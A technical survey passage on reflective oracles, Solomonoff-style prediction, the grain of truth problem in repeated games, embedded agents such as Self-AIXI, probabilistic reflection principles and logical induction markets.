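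- Take a continuous weight that is 0 up to 1/2 + ε and 1 from 1/2 + 2ε. All the bits it counts are 0, although their forecasts exceed 1/2, so the average error is always below −1/2. This contradicts the theorem unless the total weight is finite. Only finitely many forecasts can therefore exceed 1/2 + 2ε. The same reasoning applies below 1/2, so the forecasts converge to 1/2.
- With a weight of 1 for every forecast, the theorem implies that the average bit also converges to 1/2. Half of the bits are therefore 0, which means that about half of the forecasts are above 1/2 and the rest are not.
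- If we divide the forecasts exactly at 1/2, every bit is 0 in one group and 1 in the other.

The forecasts pass every continuous test but fail the sharp one as badly as possible, because anyone who could compare them exactly with 1/2 would predict every bit correctly. No machine with access to O generates this sequence with probability 1, since ξ would then learn it. Such a machine can't make the exact comparison, because O answers queries about the threshold 1/2 randomly when the forecast equals 1/2, as it does in the environment that outputs the less likely bit.

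### Recovering every hypothesis from one predictor

Every hypothesis computable from ξ's forecasts belongs to the reflective class. Kusum also asks whether, conversely, every hypothesis in the class is computable from ξ's forecasts.

Dominance alone doesn't guarantee this. Any sequence passes through at most one of the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Given a predictor that gives every string a positive probability, Kusum changes its forecast after the nth of these histories in one of two ways, depending on the nth bit of a sequence that is not computable from the original forecasts. The new measure stays within a factor of 2 of the old one on every string. But comparing the two sets of forecasts reveals that sequence, so no program can compute the new measure from the old forecasts.

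The forecasts at the same histories can store the whole reflective class. Kusum assigns one of these histories to each pair of a machine and a history. If q is the completed machine's forecast at the history in the pair, the new predictor's forecast at the assigned history is 1/3 + q/3, so a forecast of 0.6 becomes about 0.533. A program can recover q by multiplying the stored forecast by 3 and subtracting 1. At all other histories, the new predictor makes the same forecasts as ξ.

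The new predictor still belongs to the reflective class. At the changed histories it gives each bit a probability of at least 1/3, and each sequence passes through at most one of these histories. Its probability for any string is therefore at least a third of ξ's, so it dominates every completion, and its total log loss is at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits higher than ξ's. The stored information is mostly in forecasts for histories that never occur, so an observer who sees only the forecasts along one sequence cannot recover it.

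Kusum leaves open whether the standard predictor ξ also has this property, and whether any dominant predictor in the reflective class lacks it. The example of the two measures within a factor of 2 does not settle this, because the new measure may lie outside the class.

We infer that every name of the modified predictor's forecasts has PA degree, by the same rounding argument as for reflective oracles.

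### What a computable approximation loses

If O is limit-computable, so are ξ's forecasts, but a program that approximates them never has a bound on the remaining error. An agent that has to act must stop the approximation at some point. As Sterkenburg remarks about M, the stopping rule is either computable, in which case the resulting predictor is also computable and therefore not universal, or non-computable.

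Putnam's argument applies to every such computable predictor, however long it runs before each forecast. Some computable sequence makes the predictor's forecasts wrong forever, so the predictor does not dominate all computable measures. It also loses Kusum's closure property. A program can ignore the forecasts it is given, so every computable hypothesis is computable from any predictor's forecasts. A predictor that dominated everything computable from its own forecasts would therefore dominate all computable measures, which no computable predictor does.

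*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two standard defences of M conflict. M depends on the choice of universal programming language, and the usual defence is that all versions converge to the same forecasts if a computable measure generates the data. M is also not computable, and the usual defence is that it can be approximated. But computable approximations of two versions need not converge to the same forecasts. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M for a suitable choice of language and time limit.

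The bound for incomplete models can still hold if we fix a computable list of models in advance. To derive this, we give each model on the list a positive computable weight and reserve some weight for a fair coin, so that the weights add up to 1. After each history, we look for a forecast p equal to the weighted average of 1/2 (for the coin) and the point nearest to p in each model's permitted interval. After each bit, we update the weights by Bayes' rule.

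If p changes by some amount, this average changes by at most that amount multiplied by (1 minus the coin's current weight). The map from p to the average is therefore a contraction, and a program can compute its only fixed point. The resulting predictor is the weighted mixture of the coin and the predictor's own revised versions, so it dominates them all. Kusum's proof gives the same kind of error bound for every model on the list. But Putnam's argument shows that no computable list contains every computable rule.

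## Bayesian players who must predict one another

A player in a game must act on its forecasts while its opponents try to forecast those actions, whereas the reflective predictor only has to forecast. In the simplest case, each player moves once and has the source code of all the others.

### One move each

Fallenstein and colleagues show how a shared reflective oracle lets each player maximize its expected payoff. Suppose a player can choose action 0 or action 1, with expected payoffs u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. The player constructs a machine E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above or below 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is "above" and action 0 if the answer is "below". The probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then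 optimal.

E samples a payoff by running the other players' programs. This causes no infinite regress because each program calls the oracle once and halts.

In Matching Pennies, let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads (action 1). The first player wins 1 if the choices match, so its expected payoff is s₂ from heads and 1 − s₂ from tails. Its machine E₁ therefore outputs 1 with probability s₂. The second player wins 1 if the choices differ, so its machine E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁.

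- If s₂ is above 1/2, the oracle must tell the first player to choose heads, so s₁ = 1. E₂ then never outputs 1, so the second player chooses tails and s₂ = 0, a contradiction.
- If s₂ is below 1/2, the first player chooses tails, so s₁ = 0. E₂ then always outputs 1, so s₂ = 1, again a contradiction.

So s₂ = 1/2, and similar reasoning gives s₁ = 1/2. Each player's action is random because the oracle answers randomly at an exact tie, not because the player's program tosses a coin. The two players' actions are independent because separate calls to the oracle are independent.

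Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries reflectively. For every Nash equilibrium, there is also a reflective oracle that makes the players play it. When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one they play.

Wyeth and colleagues extend this to games with infinitely many rounds. Kleene's recursion theorem lets each player's program refer to the source code of all the players, work out the environment the others create, and play a best reply to it. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But these players know each other's strategies from the start, so they have nothing to learn.

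### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games between players who don't know each other's strategies. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every action. It starts with a prior over the other players' strategies, updates that prior by Bayes' rule, and maximizes its expected discounted payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium if every prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

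This condition is hard to meet because the other players' actual strategies are best replies to their own priors. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players whose priors cover the class.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategy g_t cooperates until round t and defects afterwards, but if anyone defects earlier, it defects forever from then on. The class contains g_t for every t, and g_∞, which never defects first. After any defection, a player expects its opponent to defect forever, so it should do the same. Before any defection, both players have always cooperated, so the only decision is when to defect first. So for any prior over the class, some member of the class is a best reply. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

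Leike and colleagues note that this no longer works if the class also contains tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 5 and cooperating alone 0, and each round counts half as much as the one before. Against tit-for-tat, every strategy in the enlarged class earns a total of 6. Alternating between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0, …, for a total of about 6.67. A player that is nearly sure it faces tit-for-tat therefore has no best reply in the class.

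### Two impossibility results

Matching Pennies shows why larger classes are difficult. If both players were deterministic and learned to predict each other, both would eventually win every round, which is impossible.

John Nachbar generalized this difficulty in papers published in 1997 and 2005. His result applies to repeated games like Matching Pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and moving second is an advantage. As Wyeth and colleagues state it, no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

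- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The class remains the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as renaming the actions.
- For some fixed ε > 0 and every strategy π in the class, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which π gives a probability above ε.
- Each player always has an approximate best reply in the class.

The third property, called purity, fails for the strategies that machines can carry out with a reflective oracle. One such strategy queries the oracle in round t about which action machine number t is more likely to take, then takes the opposite action. If machine t is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so the strategy has no chance of taking that machine's action in round t. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore takes at least one action that this strategy has no chance of taking.

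Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) instead assumed that each payoff includes a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomizes only if its two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. This has probability 0 when the payoffs are random, so the players don't randomize. If they could also predict each other, each would exploit the other's predictable choices, so with probability 1 they do not learn to predict each other.

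Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs. They add that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value, because the way it completes machines that may never halt affects the players' forecasts. But only countably many payoffs are computable with any given oracle, so a payoff drawn at random has probability 0 of being one of them. We infer that the positive results below cover almost none of Foster and Young's perturbed games. One could construct a new oracle for machines that read the perturbed payoffs, but then every player's prior would depend on everyone's payoffs.

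### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues proposed the first large class of strategies that solves the problem. It contains every strategy that a machine with access to a reflective oracle O can carry out. Such a machine reads a player's past actions and percepts and outputs the next action. If it may fail to produce an action, the class includes its completion. The class contains all computable strategies, as well as a mixture ζ, constructed as for the reflective predictor, that dominates every member.

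Suppose a player uses ζ as its prior for each opponent. Its best reply belongs to the class for the following reasons.

1. Combining the rules of the game with ζ for each opponent gives a single machine with access to O, which serves as the player's environment.
2. The player can compute the value of each action to any accuracy by considering all possible futures up to some distant round. Later rounds add at most the discount weight that remains.
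3. Approximations cannot settle a tie, so the player asks the oracle to compare two actions, as in the one-move game. With more than two actions, it compares each new action with the best so far.

This procedure is itself a machine with access to O, so every other player's prior gives it positive weight. The class of computable strategies lacks this property, because some computable strategies have no computable best reply.

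Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three original authors, completed the solution. The 2016 paper had suggested that the class meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but it didn't prove this and wrongly required all players to know that the others are Bayesian. The later paper also extends the oracle to players with different sets of actions. Separate oracles for the players would have to answer questions about one another, so the paper uses a single oracle that accounts for the type of output each machine should produce.

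### Known games

Wyeth and colleagues prove that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to infinitely repeated games with computable payoffs if every player uses ζ as its prior for each opponent and plays a best reply in the class. Then, for any ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which the players' behavior is ε-close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The players do not have to start near an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a Bayesian player whose past opponents usually played rock may well begin with paper.

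Matching Pennies shows how exact ties can arise from learning. Suppose both players care only about the current round. With probability 1, their forecasts converge to each other's actual probabilities. If the first player thinks heads is more likely than tails in some late round, it plays heads with certainty. The second player's forecast is accurate enough by then to expect heads, so it plays tails with certainty. But then the first player should have expected tails, which is a contradiction. The other cases fail in the same way, so we infer that from some round on, both players' forecasts are exactly 1/2 and the oracle's answers approach fair coin tosses.

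As with the reflective predictor, the dominance of ζ limits the expected number of large forecasting errors, but not how late they can occur.

### Unknown games

Players may also have to learn the rules of the game, and may not know that other players exist. Each player's prior then covers all environments that machines with access to the oracle O can generate, including those that contain other players with the same oracle.

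A grain of truth is then not enough, because a Bayes-optimal player may believe that an unfamiliar action leads to a permanent loss, never try it, and so never learn that it was safe. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, which forces a player to explore. The player draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best strategy for that environment until the remaining discount weight has fallen to a chosen fraction of its value at the time of the draw. Then it draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 0.1, the player follows each strategy for 22 steps. The fraction shrinks towards 0 over time, so the player follows each new strategy for longer than the last.

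If the prior weights are computable and add up to 1, Thompson sampling belongs to the class of strategies. By an earlier theorem about single agents, the expected gap between the player's value and the best achievable value then approaches 0. The probability that the gap exceeds ε is at most the expected gap divided by ε, so it approaches 0 too. Hence the probability that each player's strategy is an ε-best reply to the others approaches 1.

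This is weaker than the result for known games, because a player may fall short infinitely many times, as long as those times become rare. The gap is also relative only to what the player can achieve from its current position. A player who explores into an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal from then on, since its actions no longer affect the outcome.

### What "limit-computable strategies" means

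Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and with one of these the Thompson sampling strategies are limit-computable too. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that some limit-computable strategies converge to ε-best replies in every computable game.

For every history and action, a program produces guesses that converge to the strategy's probability of that action, with no computable error bound. Leike and colleagues compare this to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The convergence theorem applies to the limiting strategies, not to a player that stops the program at some stage.

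For a fixed number of rounds there are only finitely many histories, so after enough guesses the program is accurate to within 0.01 for all of them. But no program can compute, for every number of rounds and every accuracy, how many guesses are enough. If one could, the limiting strategies would be computable, but we can show that no computable strategy has the property in the theorem.

For any computable player that chooses between A and B, there is a computable game that estimates the player's probability of choosing A to within 1/8. If the estimate is at most 1/2, the game pays 1 for A and 0 for B. Otherwise it pays 1 for B and 0 for A. The player's chance of being paid is therefore at most 5/8 in every round. A strategy that runs the same computation on its own history is paid every time, so the player's expected payoff per round is always at least 3/8 below that of the best reply. Any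 program that stops the approximation according to a computable rule is itself a computable player, so it fails in such a game.

### Do the players have to share an oracle?

All these results assume that everyone uses the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is hard to justify as a model of people. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or subagents within one mind.

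In the game where two players each receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, some reflective oracle makes both choose A, and another makes both choose B. If the first player uses an oracle that selects A and the second uses one that selects B, both receive 0. Each player responds correctly to its oracle's description of the other, but the oracle describes a player who uses that same oracle. In Matching Pennies, using different oracles does no harm because every reflective oracle selects the game's only equilibrium.

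In a repeated game, learning can correct some mismatches. If the second player always chooses B, the first will learn this, because that strategy is computable. But a strategy computed with another oracle may lie outside the first player's hypothesis class. We can derive an extreme case because a reflective oracle may complete a non-halting machine in any way.

Suppose the first player uses an oracle O, and the second uses a different reflective oracle O′ and always takes the action that the first considers less likely. For some choice of O′, this strategy is the completion of a machine that never halts. The first player gives the second's action a probability of at most 1/2 in every round, and never learns to predict it. The theorem no longer guarantees that two Bayes-optimal players will converge if their oracles differ, but this example doesn't show that they would fail to, because its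 second player isn't trying to maximize its payoff.

Players who approximate an oracle face a similar problem. If they run the same search with the same list of queries, their approximations converge to the same oracle. But at any given time they may be at different stages of the search, with partial oracles that favor different equilibria, and neither can tell whether its own search has settled. If they search in different orders, they may approach different oracles.

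Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption easier to defend when a single agent predicts itself. It makes sense for an agent to use the same oracle in its beliefs about itself and about its environment. The environment doesn't have to use an oracle, as long as it belongs to the agent's class.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones, whereas AIXI plans them all. It uses one Bayesian mixture to predict the environment and another to predict its own strategy. It then takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming its later actions follow its prediction of itself.

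The original analysis assumed that the agent's actual strategy belongs to the class of strategies it considers when predicting itself, but gave no example of one. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

It is less clear whether Self-AIXI learns to act as well as an agent that plans ahead. At first it optimizes only one step. Once it has learned to predict that it will do this, its predicted future already includes one step of optimization, so optimizing the current action amounts to planning two steps ahead. Further learning should extend the plan. To turn this idea into a proof, Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's self-prediction is not much worse after actions the agent doesn't normally take.

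*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example in which this assumption fails. An agent on an island can stay or jump into the water, where it can swim to a better island or drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability 0.4, it values jumping at 0.4 and stays. It therefore never discovers that it would choose to swim once in the water. An agent that planned two steps ahead would jump.

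Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with a Solomonoff prior may never converge to a best reply, even though its prior contains a grain of truth. For any fixed number of planning steps, this happens for some computable environment and choice of universal machine. An agent can avoid the problem by gradually planning further ahead.

### Agents that predict their actions and percepts together

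Wyeth proposes an embedded agent that applies the reflective predictor to the whole sequence of its actions and percepts, instead of predicting them separately. Like Self-AIXI, it optimizes only its current action. This lets it learn that it may lose control of its later actions. For example, radiation in some rooms of a nuclear site may flip bits in a robot's hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms with a plan to behave properly, but Wyeth's agent can learn that the plan fails there.

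With a reflective oracle, predicting the whole sequence makes little difference to the agent's beliefs. Wyeth shows that the joint predictor and the pair of separate predictors each dominate the other, so their total losses differ by at most a constant. Wyeth also stated a theorem that an agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its decision rule, but later marked the proof as broken. The proof doesn't account for the agent underestimating the value of actions it never takes.

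Meulemans and colleagues develop a similar idea for several agents, which treat their own actions as evidence about agents that resemble them, as in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. A Solomonoff prior encourages this, because a world with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated programs. In one repeated version of the dilemma, agents settle on mutual cooperation if they give enough prior weight to facing a copy, and on mutual defection otherwise.

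### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues construct their agents in two ways, one with an ordinary reflective oracle and one with their own variant. The variant answers questions only about ρ, a universal mixture of the machines that use this variant. They call ρ a reflective universal inductor.

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does machine T output 1 with probability above p? | Does ρ give bit b a probability above p after this history? |
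| Probability that a machine never answers | Goes to the possible outputs | Stays missing |
| Oracle calls per output | Unlimited | Limited to a number set before the first call |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Planning | Exact, with an infinite horizon | Approximate, with a growing horizon and shrinking error |

The limit on calls appears to be necessary if the oracle does not assign the missing probability, the chance that a machine never halts, to any output. A machine might repeat one query until it receives the answer 1, and then output 1. It eventually halts if the oracle answers 1 with any positive probability, but never halts if that probability is 0. This jump in its chance of halting can prevent a fixed point from existing. A reflective oracle can fill the gap between 0 and 1 by assigning the missing probability to an output. Limiting the number of calls prevents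 the jump, because a machine's output probabilities then vary continuously with the oracle's answers.

Both constructions solve the grain of truth problem for their own agents, and in both the agents converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium. Each agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, which are nearly accurate about what will happen but may be wrong about what would follow from actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues show that, in general environments, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs, since each agent may believe that any other action would be disastrous. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the one for Thompson sampling, which compares the players' performance with what they could actually achieve. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting Thompson sampling to their embedded agents for future work.

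The oracle for the universal inductor ρ is not computable. If it were, a program could compute ρ's forecasts. But ρ dominates every computable measure, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor does.

The proof that some reflective oracles are low does not carry over directly. It required that a program could confirm any violation of the oracle's conditions. Here a violation involves the ratio ρ(hb)/ρ(h), and an ordinary program can only approximate ρ from below. We can still derive an upper bound using a halting oracle.

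1. For any machine, string and tolerance, a halting oracle can find a time after which the machine is unlikely to produce the string, whatever answers it receives. This works because the number of calls is limited.
2. A halting oracle can also find finitely many machines that carry almost all the prior weight. Together with the first step, this makes it possible to compute ρ(h) to any accuracy from the answers of the oracle under test.
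3. A program with a halting oracle can therefore confirm every violation in finite time. Since Meulemans and colleagues prove that a valid oracle exists, the low basis theorem, applied to programs with a halting oracle, provides one that a program can compute if it has an oracle for the halting problem of such programs.

This is one level above the limit-computable reflective oracles. The argument leaves open whether some reflective universal inductor is also limit-computable.

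## Assigning probabilities to one's own beliefs

The players and predictors discussed so far assign probabilities to actions and observations. An agent that reasons about its own reasoning also needs probabilities for statements, such as "program 12 halts" or "I give this statement a probability below 1/2". The second statement resembles the liar paradox, which limits what a formal language can express about truth.

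In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth. If such a language had a predicate True such that True(φ) held exactly when φ did, it could express a sentence G that holds exactly when True(not G) does, so G would hold exactly when G did not. Logicians usually respond with a hierarchy of languages, each defining truth only for those below it, or with a third truth value, "undefined". *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* points out that a third value leaves many useful sentences undefined, not only paradoxes.

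In a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed using probabilities instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

### The reflection principle

Let P assign a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence. P is coherent if there is a probability distribution over complete consistent theories such that P(φ) is the probability that a randomly drawn theory contains φ. This holds exactly when logically valid sentences have probability 1, logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ. P should also give probability 1 to the theorems of some background theory T, such as Peano arithmetic.

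The language contains a symbol for P, so its sentences can describe P's values. Ideally, P would assign the sentence "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1 whenever it is true and a lower probability whenever it is false. No coherent P can do this. Let G be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1" and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were 1, P would also assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", which would be false and so should have a lower probability.

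The 2013 draft keeps only the first half of the requirement. Its reflection principle is that, for all rational a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1. This allows P(G) = 1. P then assigns probability 1 to the false sentence "P(G) < 1", but it also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) > r" for every rational r < 1, so its error about P(G) is smaller than any positive rational number.

With a lower threshold, let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.8".

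- If P(G) were above 0.8, P would be certain of "P(G) > 0.8", so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) were below 0.8, P would be certain of "P(G) < 0.8", so P(G) would be 1.
- So P(G) = 0.8. P must then be certain that P(G) is within ε of 0.8 for every rational ε > 0, but it can be uncertain about which side of 0.8 P(G) is on. It gives "P(G) < 0.8" a probability of 0.8.

The contrarian machine has a consistent answer because the oracle can randomize at a tie. Here, P can be uncertain at a tie.

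*Walkthrough* sketches a proof that such a P exists, similar to the one for reflective oracles. The proof uses the set of all coherent assignments that give T's theorems probability 1. For each member P of this set, f(P) is the set of members that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b".

- f(P) is not empty. T places no restrictions on the symbol P, so T is consistent with any finite number of the collected statements, and therefore with all of them.
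- f(P) is convex, because the average of two assignments that are certain of a statement is also certain of it.
- The graph of f is closed. Let P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and let members Qₙ of f(Pₙ) converge to Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n, so Qₙ gives the statement "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1. In the limit, Q does too.

The last step needs open intervals. With closed intervals, P(φ) could equal a even though every Pₙ(φ) was below a, and Q might then assign probability less than 1 to the statement that P(φ) is at least a. By the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to f(P), and this P satisfies the reflection principle.

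P cannot assign probability 1 to its own reflection principle. Suppose it did, and that it also assigned probability 1 to the claim that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. The first G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the principle would give "P(G) < 1" probability 1, so G would also have probability 1, a contradiction. The principle therefore requires P(G) = 1. But P would assign probability 1 to every premise of this argument, and so to its conclusion, "P(G) = 1". That conclusion implies that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0.

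### Coherence alone is not computable

Let P be any coherent assignment that gives the theorems of Peano arithmetic probability 1, whether or not it satisfies the reflection principle. *Walkthrough* describes how to draw a complete theory from P by going through the sentences in order and adding each one, or its negation, with the appropriate conditional probability. A deterministic version of this procedure shows that P is not computable.

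1. Let C be the conjunction of the sentences accepted so far, which always has positive probability. At the start, C is a logically valid sentence.
2. For the next sentence S, P(C) = P(C and S) + P(C and not S), so at least one of the two terms is positive.
3. Approximate both terms until one of them is certain to be positive. Accept S if it is the first, and the negation of S if it is the second. Then go on to the next sentence.

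For every sentence in the language, either it or its negation is accepted. Peano arithmetic can't refute the conjunction of any finite set of accepted sentences, because that conjunction would then have probability 0. The accepted sentences therefore form a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic.

If P were computable, a program could carry out these steps and then guess that program i outputs 1 if the theory contains the sentence "program i outputs 1", and 0 otherwise. Peano arithmetic proves the correct output of every program that halts, so these guesses would be correct for every program that outputs 0 or 1. No program can be such a consistent guesser, so P is not computable.

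Two names of P may lead to different theories, but each theory is complete and consistent, so every name of P has PA degree. The obstacle is coherence rather than self-reference, because even a reasoner that never considers its own beliefs can't compute coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic.

### A reflective assignment that is low

We can derive an upper bound in the same way as for reflective oracles. Describe P by the list of its values. The list fails to be a coherent reflective assignment for Peano arithmetic exactly if one of these violations occurs:

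- Peano arithmetic proves φ, but P(φ) < 1.
- Peano arithmetic proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, but P(φ) ≠ P(ψ).
- P(φ) ≠ P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
- a < P(φ) < b, but P("a < P(φ) < b") < 1.

A program can confirm any of these violations in finite time, and some list has no violations, because a reflective P exists. As with the oracles, it follows that some such P is low, and therefore limit-computable, and that any consistent guesser can compute such a P. We conclude that constructing a coherent reflective assignment takes the same minimum computing power as constructing a reflective oracle.

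A commenter on the forum post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* objects that the draft does not show P to be definable in the language itself, so the theorem may rely on a hidden metalanguage. But arithmetic can define every limit-computable assignment, including the low one, although P need not be certain that its own symbol agrees with that definition. The commenter also guesses that P could take only the values 0 and 1. The sentence G, which is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.8", rules this out if the principle covers sentences that mention P.

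### Beliefs as prices in a market

A program's guesses at a limit-computable probability assignment may be absurd for arbitrarily long. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) places a condition on the whole sequence of guesses and gives a program that meets it.

A deductive process produces a growing list of proved sentences. By day n, for example, the list may contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner assigns a rational price between 0 and 1 to each of finitely many sentences. A share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at the prices it sets.

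A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. On each day, the trader's holdings have a net worth under every truth assignment consistent with the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

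If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, a trader that buys one share a day exploits the market. It risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, and every share it buys after that earns a guaranteed 50 cents. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, but together they are worth at least $10.

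A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, meaning that no such trader makes unbounded profits with a finite tolerance for risk (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*).

### One day with one sentence and one trader

The market maker, the part of the program that sets prices, receives the day's strategy before it sets a price. Suppose it is day 5, there is only one sentence φ, and the only trader buys 1 − 2x² shares of φ at price x, where a negative number means selling. The trader would buy one share at a price of 0 and sell one at a price of 1.

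Garrabrant and colleagues define a price-adjustment map that adds the number of shares the trader buys to the price, counting sales as negative, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Here the trader buys 1 − 2x² shares at price x, so the map takes x to x + 1 − 2x², with the same cutoff. The map is continuous because the strategy is, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. At a fixed point, the trader can buy shares only at a price of 1 and sell them only at a price of 0, so it cannot make a profit. The only fixed point in this example is 1/√2, or about 0.707, where the trader neither buys nor sells.

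The market maker can't post this price because it is irrational. Instead, it searches the rational prices for one at which the trader would earn at most 2^−n on day n, whether φ is true or false. On day 5, the limit is 1/32, or about 0.031. If it goes through the fractions in order of their denominators, it considers these prices, among others:

| Price | Trade | Profit if φ is true | Profit if φ is false |
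|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Buys 0.500 shares | 0.250 | −0.250 |
| 2/3 | Buys 0.111 shares | 0.037 | −0.074 |
| 3/4 | Sells 0.125 shares | −0.031 | 0.094 |
| 5/7 | Sells 0.020 shares | −0.006 | 0.015 |

It stops at 5/7, the first price where neither profit exceeds the limit. On day 4, with a limit of 0.0625, it would have stopped at 2/3.

The search always ends because profits depend continuously on the price and are at most 0 at the fixed point. The market maker can check each candidate exactly because strategies use only rational numbers, prices, addition, multiplication, maximums and a form of division that avoids small denominators. Over all days, the trader earns less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so it does not exploit the market.

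A posted price far from every fixed point does no harm, because the limit applies to the trader's profit, not to that distance.

### From one trader to all of them

To defeat every polynomial-time trader, the program combines them into one. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and each pair is a trader. A trader makes no trade on a day when its program exceeds the time limit or produces no valid strategy. On day n, the combined strategy includes only the first n traders on the list.

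Some of these traders would take ever larger risks. The program therefore runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget b, and scales down any trade that could bring the trader's total losses above b dollars. It gives trader k with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b). With these weights, the traders' combined losses can never exceed $2.

If any trader exploited the market, it would do so with some finite budget. Its share of the combined profits would grow without limit, while the others could lose at most $2, so the combined trader would exploit the market too. But the market maker keeps the combined trader's total profit below $1, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

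The market maker needs to foresee only the current day's total trades. *Market Logic I* emphasizes that the traders do not have to be rational in any sense.

### What the prices achieve, and when

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the following properties, among others, from the criterion. None of them constrains any particular day.

| Property | As the days pass | On a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Prices converge to a coherent assignment P∞ | "φ and ψ" may cost more than ψ |
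| Theorems that a fast program can list | The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 | A theorem may have a price of 0 |
| Calibration | Sentences with prices near 0.8 are true about 80% of the time, if that frequency converges | The record so far may be far off |
| Self-knowledge | Errors about the day's own prices approach 0 | The reasoner may misjudge its own prices |
| Self-trust | Prices approach the reasoner's expectation of its own later prices | The reasoner may expect a price to rise |

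Someone could set every price on day 23 to 0, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because any finite number of bad days gives traders only a limited profit. On day 17, the price of "φ and ψ" could be 0.12 and the price of ψ 0.01, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%.

Prices converge because a trader could otherwise keep making a profit by buying a share whenever its price fell below some level and selling it whenever the price rose above a higher one. The limits are coherent for a similar reason. If φ and ψ exclude each other but the price of "φ or ψ" stayed below the sum of their prices, a trader could make a guaranteed profit every day by buying a share of "φ or ψ" and selling a share each of φ and ψ.

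The result about theorems is stronger than convergence because it also covers timing. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can prove this for each input only by running the program. As n grows, the probability assigned on day n to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1, even if running the program on that input takes far longer. The probabilities of the three possible outputs also start to add up to about 1 long before anyone knows which output is correct.

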